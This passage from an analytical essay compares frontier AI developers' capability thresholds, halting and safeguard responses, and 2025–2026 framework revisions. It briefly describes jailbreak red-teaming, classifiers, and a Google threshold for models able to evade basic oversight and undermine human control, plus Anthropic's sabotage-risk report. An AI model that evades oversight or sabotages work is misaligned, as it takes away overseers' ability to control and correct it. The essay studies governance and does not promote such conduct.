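Now suppose a model raises the novice's chance to 0.9 on nine of the steps and doesn't help at all with the tenth. The chance of success becomes

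0.9⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.116

or about one in nine. The novice is now nearly 20,000 times as likely to succeed, but the model hasn't done the task end-to-end. If it also raised the tenth step to 0.9, the overall chance would be about 0.35, only three times higher. Almost all of the increase in danger comes before the model meets the qualifier.

A model could also meet the qualifier without being very dangerous. If it could attempt all ten steps alone, with a 0.3 chance of success at each, it would occasionally complete the project end-to-end. But it would be no better than an unaided novice unless someone ran it an enormous number of times.

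The figure of 20,000 depends on the assumptions. If the novice can try each step twice, the chance of success is about 0.0012 without the model and about 0.47 with it. The model then makes success roughly 390 times as likely, although the danger with the model is greater than when the novice has one try per step. The steps might also not be independent. In the extreme case, three novices in ten can do every step and the rest can do none. The model then adds nothing, because the three would have succeeded anyway and the others still can't do the tenth step. Real projects probably lie somewhere between these cases.

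"End-to-end" is a much better qualifier when the remaining step is almost impossible. If the novice had a one in a million chance at the tenth step, the model would still make success 20,000 times as likely, but the overall chance would be about one in 2.6 million. Developers worry about overreacting to this kind of case. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because people also need laboratories and dangerous materials. It recommends looking at the whole supply chain, including protections unrelated to AI. But "end-to-end" treats a step that novices manage three times in ten the same as one they almost never manage.

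Meta's rules have a similar gap. A model that helped with nine steps might uniquely enable a scenario that covered those nine. Meta would then look for further barriers. If it counted the tenth step as one, it could move the model down to High, even though about one novice in nine could now complete the project.

The model might not even get that far, because Meta's initial tests check whether a model has all of the "enabling capabilities" that Meta considers essential to a scenario. If the tenth step was on that list, the model would lack a required capability and Meta would continue training. The Center for AI Policy objected to this requirement because a model that helps with only one important step wouldn't meet the threshold for certain mitigations. The criticism is fair for the Critical level, but Meta also promised not to release a model that gave significant uplift towards a scenario.

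### The case for narrow wording

Developers have a serious reason to word thresholds narrowly, which is that many dangerous skills are also useful. Meta's examples of enabling capabilities include PhD-level expertise in biology, which would help a drug company as well as someone making a weapon. If that skill alone required a halt, Meta would have to stop developing models whose users were nearly all harmless. Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a capability, and to judge whether a model could actually enable harm.

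Focusing on outcomes might also keep the rules valid for longer. Meta expected capabilities to change as the technology developed, while the catastrophes people want to prevent would stay much the same. It also thought the approach would direct effort to the most urgent dangers instead of spreading it across theoretical ones. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a list of capabilities can miss how people will use a model after its release. But it is difficult to write realistic scenarios that cover everything important, and there will be no threshold for a scenario that nobody thought of.

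These arguments justify thresholds based on outcomes, but not every qualifier. A developer can ask whether a model would contribute to a catastrophe without asking whether it is the only model that would. "Uniquely" also works against the aim of lasting rules, because a model's status can change whenever a rival releases something. Meta's April 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, kept the focus on outcomes but made "substantially contribute to" the main standard.

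The same is true of "without human intervention". A developer could exclude harmless skills by specifying the harm, the attacker and the amount of uplift, while still counting models that need occasional human help. OpenAI already does this in its expert route for biological threats.

Meta also said that it wanted to prevent catastrophes "without unduly hindering innovation". This is direct evidence that a developer considered the effect on innovation when it drafted its thresholds, as we would expect if halting rules influence where developers set them. But it is weak evidence that the promise to halt was the reason, because Meta was explaining its approach to all three levels, and only one of them required it to stop.

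## How safeguard thresholds work and how early they have been crossed

A model can cross a safeguard threshold by giving an attacker meaningful help, even if the attacker still has to do much of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI first acted on such thresholds in 2025, before either was sure that a model had crossed one.

OpenAI's procedure is typical. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that indirectly measure the dangerous ability, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. Its internal advisory group then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.

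If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each one, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross one, without waiting for a formal determination.

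### What a model must be able to do

The table shows three developers' thresholds. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in August 2026. The other two come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, although the main response to reaching one is safeguards.

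| Developer and area | A model crosses if | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: biological and chemical | it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, High: cybersecurity | it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use |
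| OpenAI, High: AI self-improvement | its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Classifiers, vetted access, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security controls |
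| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Security level 2+, and a safety case before external release |
| Google DeepMind: cybersecurity | it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same |
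| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation (exploratory) | it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm | The same |
| Google DeepMind: accelerating AI research | the company has used it to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3, and a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
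| Google DeepMind: automating AI research | it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case |

The security levels follow a scale that RAND, a US research institute, devised for protecting model weights. Higher levels are meant to withstand stronger attackers. Google added level 2+ to cover insiders and well-funded groups that don't work for a state.

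OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. None of the three quantifies how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", so the wording leaves a lot of room for judgement.

Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't put Google's misuse thresholds out of reach, as it could with Meta's under the "uniquely enable" test. But Google does consider rivals' models when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If other public models are just as capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

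Anthropic has narrowed its wording. In May 2025 the threshold covered significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current version drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the phrase about catastrophic damages. Evidently, a developer can narrow a threshold even when crossing it only triggers safeguards.

### Google's early-warning tests

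Google DeepMind places another trigger, an "alert threshold", below each critical capability level. Its early-warning evaluations test the specific ways someone could use a model to cause harm. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The alert should come early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold.

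In April 2026 Google also added "tracked capability levels", which help it spot less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026). One level covers weapons uplift that could lead to "significant but not severe harm". Google requires a safety case only at the critical levels, so the lower thresholds come with a lighter response.

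### The first crossings

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 early in 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below the company's first weapons threshold to need no new protection. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to protect its next top model more strongly, whether or not tests had shown a need. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and expected to need practice to get them right.

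Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It did better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks such as acquiring a virus, and experts who probed it for dangerous help found its behaviour more worrying. Some outside testers told the company that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic applied the stronger standard to Opus 4 although it still hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections.

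Anthropic added classifiers that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards. The company also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, looks for them on forums and black markets, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new jailbreak. Vetted organisations can get exemptions.

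To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them at that speed would take a long time, giving the company more chance to notice the theft.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent could do multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, and that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on some safety tests. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

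The company trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and built systems that flag suspicious requests for experts to review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on social media that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure the model was dangerous (Fortune, 2025). In August OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, using almost the same words.

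OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. OpenAI later assessed other models as High in cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google's nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is an alert threshold. According to Google's model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that records and analyses companies' policy documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this threshold but not the critical level, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it. Google continued to add mitigations. Anthropic and OpenAI treated a doubtful case as if the model had crossed the threshold, whereas Google found that its models hadn't crossed the critical level, so it didn't have to produce a safety case.

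### The "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic's 2025 rules required stronger protections for any model that reached the threshold and any model that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic activated the protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" the need for them. A developer that instead waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold can release a model without any new safeguards while it is still unsure.

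OpenAI's framework doesn't contain the same rule. OpenAI makes each determination by judging all the evidence, and treats test results as a lower bound on what people might later get a model to do. With ChatGPT agent it chose to act despite doubt, but it could have waited for better evidence under its published rules.

The "cannot rule out" standard triggers safeguards earlier than the threshold's wording suggests. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so a model can stay in Karnofsky's grey zone for some time. The timing depends partly on the quality of the tests. If two developers have identical models, the one with worse tests will sooner reach the point where it cannot rule out a capability.

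This would be a very expensive standard for a halt. A developer that acts on doubt will often act unnecessarily, and under the cost-loss rule that is much easier to accept when the action is adding filters than when it is halting for several months.

Safeguards are also easier to undo than a halt. Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, whereas a company can't recover the months it loses to a halt. Safeguards also become less burdensome once a company has built the first set. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones.

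Google DeepMind uses the same standard in one of its tracked capability levels. A model reaches that level if it is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The response is to assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. Google could set such a low bar because the first response is only an assessment.

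Google's security recommendations are a more direct example of adjusting a response to its cost. Google recommends only level 2+ security for its cyber threshold, partly because stronger security would probably sacrifice more innovation than the danger warrants. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends much costlier security, but emphasises that the whole industry has to adopt it.

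Anthropic has not always treated a threshold as crossed when it was unsure. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that the company had found and reduced the main risks from a model with harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and so did much of the work that a crossing would have required.

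These cases fit the claim that developers accept weaker evidence when the response is safeguards. But we can't tell from them how the same companies would have behaved if the response had been a halt, because no company faced the same evidence under a halting rule. Anthropic had also decided to build its protections before it saw the final results for Claude Opus 4, so by then it was easier for Anthropic to act on doubt than it would have been for an unprepared company.

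### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It had already said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical. If the standard for both levels is that OpenAI couldn't rule them out, the gap is six months.

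The seven-month gap between the two determinations only roughly measures how fast the capability grew. The true gap was shorter if GPT-5.3-Codex was really below High, and longer if an earlier model had already reached High unnoticed.

OpenAI meant the lower threshold, High, to give it time to prepare for Critical. For AI self-improvement, it says it needs to have made significant progress on security, safety research and operations by the time a model reaches High, because it will need them in place at Critical. In 2025 it also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026.

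Seven months may be enough to improve filters and monitoring, but it is probably too short for the hardest security work. Karnofsky thought that work would amount to a pause even with about two years' notice.

### Who decides that the safeguards are good enough

A developer that crosses a safeguard threshold judges its own safeguards. OpenAI promises outside testing of safeguards under the same conditions as outside testing of capabilities. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

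Outsiders can struggle to check whether a developer has met its safeguard standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would satisfy OpenAI's standard for misuse safeguards. A later forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that the High security standard is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

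The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was more positive about ChatGPT agent. *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's precautionary rating, detailed system card and extensive outside testing as a model for other developers, although NTI still had questions about whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

Halting thresholds have this problem too, because the developer still decides whether its model has crossed them. But a safeguard threshold also requires a judgement about whether the protections work, and that judgement can go out of date as attackers learn. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

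Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws. Anthropic reports that this and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it found effective fixes. The testing let the company learn from these occasional failures before an attacker used them.

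A model can pass this kind of test and still sometimes give dangerous information. Anthropic's main worry is a jailbreak that gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The protections are not meant to stop a trick that gets one answer, because Anthropic thinks an attacker would need help over a long time and many interactions. If some attackers need only one missing answer, the safeguards could meet their standard and still fail to prevent harm.

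SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, evaluated ChatGPT agent and tried to get dangerous help from it, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI also set up a programme to reward people who find ways around its biological safeguards. These tests are better evidence than a company's own assurance, but they are not fully independent, because the developers control access to the models and decide how to respond to the findings.

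### False alarms

Setting a threshold early will sometimes trigger safeguards on a model that isn't dangerous, and safeguards will sometimes block people doing nothing wrong. Anthropic says some wrongful blocking is inevitable, but that it reduced the problem significantly before release and expects the remaining errors to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Its exemptions for vetted organisations should help biologists at established institutions, but probably not students or independent researchers.

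These burdens fall mostly on users, so a developer may give them too little weight. Halting thresholds raise the opposite worry, that a developer may delay a halt too long because the burden falls on the developer itself. The burdens on users also tend to last. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might withdraw its new protections, but in its 2026 policy it promises to maintain or improve them.

If a model reaches an alert threshold but remains far from the critical level, Google DeepMind can update the threshold instead of adding protection. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but a company could also do it to remove an inconvenient warning, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

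### When crossing a threshold becomes routine

If every new OpenAI model crosses the High threshold and the company releases it anyway, staff and the public may stop treating High as a warning. OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were nearly identical, and each crossing is easier than the last because the company can reuse safeguards.

The High label also covers a wide range, from models that might barely be able to help a novice to those slightly short of Critical. Because OpenAI applies the label as a precaution, outsiders can't tell from it when a model has actually crossed the threshold.

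A routine response to the High label is what a company should want if its safeguards improve as its models do, just as airlines don't treat every pre-flight check as an emergency. The label alone isn't evidence that they do. More steps between High and Critical would make it easier to see how close a model was to the next level. Google's tracked levels add steps, but these are below its critical levels.

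### Whether anything ever has to stop

A framework made up only of safeguard thresholds might never stop a project. At Google, inadequate protection against misuse blocks only external release, so the company can keep developing the model and using it internally. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, but Google DeepMind can proceed below that level if it judges its existing security adequate.

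Anthropic's original promise to pause would have covered this situation, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons as dangerous as COVID-19, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends much stronger protections for the industry, but doesn't commit to adopting them alone.

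Anthropic has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Outsiders cannot hold the company to this, since any developer is free to pause without a framework.

A strict safeguard threshold can still block a product's release. If OpenAI never built adequate safeguards for a model rated High, its rules would require it to withhold the model indefinitely, although it could continue development under suitable security. When their models first crossed such thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the stronger protections together with the release, so outsiders couldn't see whether either company had delayed a model to prepare its safeguards.

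## Do published frameworks show the pattern?

If promising to halt leads developers to set later thresholds, a threshold that triggers a halt should require a more capable model than one that triggers safeguards against the same danger. A developer that replaces a halt with safeguards should also lower its threshold. The evidence from published frameworks is mixed for both predictions. OpenAI and Meta provide most of the support, while Anthropic, Microsoft and G42 are counterexamples.

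### Comparing developers

The table compares only thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so that the type of danger doesn't explain the differences in wording. Most frameworks cover these weapons. Microsoft's wording is the version that METR quoted in December 2025, and Amazon's comes from the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members. A row fits the claim if a narrow trigger leads to a halt, or a broad trigger leads to safeguards.

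| Developer and level | A model crosses if | Stated response | Who decides | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat "without human intervention" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Safeguards before release | The same | Yes |
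| Meta, Critical (2026) | developing it further could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | "Develop with Mitigations" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Partly |
| Meta, High (2026) | releasing it could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" | The same | Yes |
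| Anthropic, known weapons (2026) | it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Classifiers, vetted access and security controls | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds to expected severe harm | Stronger security, and a safety case before release | Internal governance body | Yes |
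| Microsoft, Critical | it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" towards a highly dangerous new threat, or "significantly lowers the barriers" to a known one for a low-skilled person | Pause if mitigations fall short | Executive officers | No |
| Amazon | it gives "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools | Safeguards, with release withheld until they are adequate | Senior leadership | Yes |

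Most rows fit the pattern, but five of the six that do are safeguard thresholds with broad triggers. Those five are weak support, because a developer might set a broad safeguard threshold whether or not halting rules lead to later thresholds. The stronger test is whether halt triggers are narrow.

In December 2025, six developers had both a biological threshold and an explicit promise to halt development in some circumstances. Of these, only OpenAI and Meta had clearly narrow triggers. Microsoft's Critical level requires only that a model give an expert meaningful uplift towards a new threat, whereas OpenAI's requires that the model enable the expert to develop the threat. A model meets G42's threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, for example by giving detailed advice. Anthropic's policy at the time covered significant help to people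 with basic technical backgrounds.

Magic falls somewhere in between. One of its examples is a model that helps a non-expert synthesise "a viable pandemic agent", which is a grave outcome but doesn't require the model to work alone.

### Halting by default and halting as a fallback

OpenAI and Meta made halting the standard response at the Critical level. OpenAI hadn't yet specified Critical safeguards when it wrote the rule, so it would have had to halt immediately if a model had crossed the threshold then. Anthropic, Microsoft and G42 planned to add protections and would halt only if those weren't ready. A developer that expects its protections to be ready in time can promise this conditional halt at an early threshold, because it doesn't expect to have to carry it out.

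The cost-loss example shows how much this matters. A halt costs 100 units and removes all of the risk, while safeguards cost 4 units and remove 80 percent of it. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 95 percent chance of having the safeguards ready when a model crosses the threshold, and will halt otherwise. Its expected cost is

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8

and the expected share of the risk it removes is

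0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81

With a possible loss of 1,000 units, the break-even probability is 8.8/810, or about 0.011. This is much closer to the 0.005 for safeguards alone than to the 0.10 for a certain halt.

The claim is therefore more plausible if we restrict it to developers that expect to have to halt. But that leaves only two examples, and we can't observe what each company expected. OpenAI and Meta may also have expected never to reach their Critical levels, in which case they would have given up little by promising to halt.

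Numerical thresholds show the same effect. Magic promises to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests are ready. The trigger is early, but the halt can be short. METR describes xAI's framework as similarly reliant on numerical benchmarks, but found that it sets conditions only for halting deployment, not development. Magic is the clearest case of a developer tying a halt in development to a number.

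The argument rests partly on developers setting their own thresholds. But company insiders decide in every row of the table, so the comparison can't show whether outsiders would set earlier halting thresholds.

### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's revision is the best available test because the company changed both its trigger and its response on the same day. According to the change log for 7 April 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the primary standard for High and Critical, and changed the response at Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The table compares the new rules with those Meta (2025) published 14 months earlier.

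| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical trigger | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could "substantially contribute to" a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Critical response | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High trigger | "Significant uplift" towards a scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute to" a scenario |
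| High response | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Outcomes that count as "net new" | People can't achieve them with existing tools and resources | People can't achieve them without general-purpose AI |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

If the claim is right, a developer that softens its response will also broaden its trigger. Meta did both. In its public account, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls the new framework "more rigorous" and says it covers more types of risk, but doesn't mention having dropped the word "Stop". Meta promises to justify its changes in the change log, but it describes this one there without giving a reason.

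### How much earlier the new trigger is

Meta calls a model a "material factor" in an outcome if the model substantially contributes to it. In the earlier example of a harmful project with ten steps, a model that helped a novice with nine of them would clearly be a material factor. But that model would probably have been rated High in 2025 too, because it gave significant uplift. The High trigger therefore barely changed, even though the change log describes a new standard for both levels.

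The bigger change is to the Critical level, which a model now reaches if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing it, for example during training. For chemical and biological weapons, these scenarios include someone stealing the weights, people misusing the model inside the company, and the model acting autonomously. Meta doesn't specify how likely a theft would have to be, and since someone could in principle steal any model's weights, almost every High model could count as Critical.

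For harm that happens only after release, "uniquely enable" is still the standard for Critical, and Meta must also be unable to mitigate the risk. The standard is somewhat easier to meet in 2026, because the definition still calls a uniquely enabling model "an essential controlling factor" but no longer says that the scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model. Meta now also includes new catastrophic risks that it can't adequately estimate or put limits on, so poor understanding of a risk can help make a model Critical.

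Meta now decides whether an outcome is "net new" by comparing it with a world without general-purpose AI, so a competitor can no longer make an outcome fail the test just by releasing a capable model. Meta also changed its cyber scenarios. In 2025, one of them required a model to compromise a fully patched company network protected by the best available security. In the 2026 version, the network needs only the security typical of its kind, which is easier to defeat. But the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which narrows the scenario.

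### How much milder the new response is

The label no longer contains the word "Stop", but the framework's table permits Meta to continue developing a Critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The accompanying text is stricter. It requires Meta to complete its risk assessments and to have safeguards "defined, implemented and validated" that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. In 2025, Meta only had to identify adequate mitigations before resuming development.

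Meta also acknowledges that the security some Critical models need, including strict limits on access to the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". This applies when a model uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. A developer that followed this text closely could halt for longer than one following the 2025 rules.

The framework doesn't specify whether the table or the stricter text takes priority. If Meta relies on the table, the word "acceptable" gives the company a lot of discretion. The 2026 rules also no longer begin with an explicit pause to look for further barriers to a catastrophe, although the requirement to complete risk assessments could have a similar effect.

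Meta may also have loosened the consequences of crossing the Critical threshold by changing how it weighs benefits. In 2025 it said that it would weigh benefits as well as risks for models below Critical. The 2026 section on benefits doesn't have this limit, so Meta could consider the commercial and social value of a Critical model when deciding what to do with it. Overall, Meta softened its response less than the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" suggests, but it did give itself more room to continue developing Critical models.

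### Earlier warnings in Meta's new rules

Meta's new framework also has some much earlier triggers. In its new risk area, loss of control, one checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more. A model that reaches this checkpoint goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta. If those tests show that the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, Meta analyzes it further to decide whether it is High or Critical.

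For cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges. If a model has at least a 75 percent chance of solving challenges in some category when allowed ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays that deployment until it has run more realistic tests. This bar is low, since a model with a 13 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

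If the claim is right, developers will accept early triggers like these, because harder tests disrupt their work much less than a halt, and a temporary release delay disrupts it less than stopping development. But Meta added most of these triggers as part of a general expansion of its testing, so they aren't evidence that dropping "Stop" made them possible. Meta could have had a two-hour checkpoint while keeping a rule to stop at Critical.

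An early trigger is also only as useful as the response that follows. Meta's example standard for releasing models above Moderate uses BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse requests for information that could help someone make biological weapons. At least 80 percent of responses should be refusals or safe answers, or 40 percent when testers use a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers 60 percent of the time under attack and still meet the example standard. Meta says it may raise these figures when the risk is greater, and it also requires strong evidence of robustness. But a developer may find it easier to accept an early safeguard threshold if the safeguards don't have to be very good.

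### Other explanations for the pattern

The top level of a severity scale covers the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum says that grading risks by severity lets organisations match their resources to the likelihood and impact of each risk. If developers halt only at their top level, the trigger for halting will be narrow even if the cost of halting had no effect on how they worded it.

Google's threshold for automating AI research is nearly as demanding as OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to halt at that level, but Google's response is stronger security and a safety case. Google's example shows that a developer can set an extreme threshold without a halting rule, which suggests that halting thresholds are narrow at least partly because they are at the top of the scale.

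**Developers copy each other.** OpenAI credits Meta for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Meta, describes extreme risks in similar terms, as severe, credible, fast-moving or irreversible, and greater than the risks from existing tools. If OpenAI borrowed from Meta's approach, their narrow halting thresholds are not fully independent evidence. But OpenAI already had a Critical level with strong qualifiers in 2023, over a year before Meta published its framework, so copying can't explain all of the similarity.

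New laws arrived at the same time as Meta's 2026 additions, some of which resemble what regulators ask for. Meta's new framework covers loss of control, as does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code. The EU code also asks signatories to proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable, and Meta's new table has almost the same condition. Regulation might explain both the wider scope and part of the change in response, though Meta doesn't say it changed its thresholds to comply with a law.

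OpenAI's response to these laws is weak evidence against the claim. Tier 3 of its governance framework uses the same wording for cyber and biological risks as the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. At that tier, however, OpenAI bases its decisions on whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, rather than promising to halt. It therefore attached a milder response to the same narrow trigger. The evidence is weak because reusing existing wording is easy and OpenAI also kept its original halting rule.

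**Early triggers can have firm responses.** In 2025 Meta's High level already covered any model that gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and the response was "Do not release". Meta chose this broad trigger even though a ban on release is costly for a company that wants people to use its model. But the ban could be temporary, and development could continue. This supports the idea that developers accept firm early responses if they are temporary or affect only part of the business.

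### Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic narrowed the wording of its threshold after it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Compared with the December 2025 version, the July 2026 version left out radiological and nuclear weapons and required the potential for catastrophic damage. If dropping a halt leads a company to lower its threshold, the wording should have become broader. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but it shows that a milder response doesn't guarantee a broader trigger.

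In 2025, OpenAI kept its rule to halt at Critical but narrowed several of its triggers, so a change in the rule can't explain the narrower triggers. OpenAI may have become more reluctant to halt as its models improved and it became more likely to reach the threshold. It also changed its criteria for which risks to include, which is a simpler explanation for why it dropped persuasion.

Among these three companies, only Meta changed its trigger and response in the way the claim predicts.

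A trigger's wording also matters less if the developer interprets it loosely. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained that its model met the Critical cybersecurity threshold because it could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". This sounds easier to satisfy than a strict reading of the threshold's phrase "without human intervention". If developers apply their thresholds more loosely than the wording suggests, comparing published frameworks will exaggerate how late they would act.

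### Cause or correlation

A few frameworks pair halting rules with narrow thresholds. OpenAI and Meta both made halting their standard response at a level defined with strong qualifiers, and used broader triggers for safeguards. This correlation is weak across all developers, because Anthropic, Microsoft and G42 promised conditional halts at much broader thresholds. It is also unclear whether the halting rules caused the narrow wording, since the top level of a scale would be extreme anyway.

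Meta's revision is better evidence, because the claim predicts that the trigger and response will change together. A company that wanted fewer constraints could have dropped "Stop" without broadening Critical. But the revision coincided with new laws, a new risk area and a new model, Muse Spark. Since Meta made both changes on the same day, the order of events can't show whether the milder response made the broader trigger acceptable. Early drafts might help settle this if they showed Meta's staff rejecting a broader trigger because it would have required a halt.

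There is some direct evidence that the burden of safety measures affects what developers write, but it concerns responses more than thresholds. OpenAI tells its internal advisers to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. Meta limits its security measures at the Critical level to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Both companies therefore consider the burden of a response when choosing one, which makes it more plausible that they also consider it when setting thresholds.

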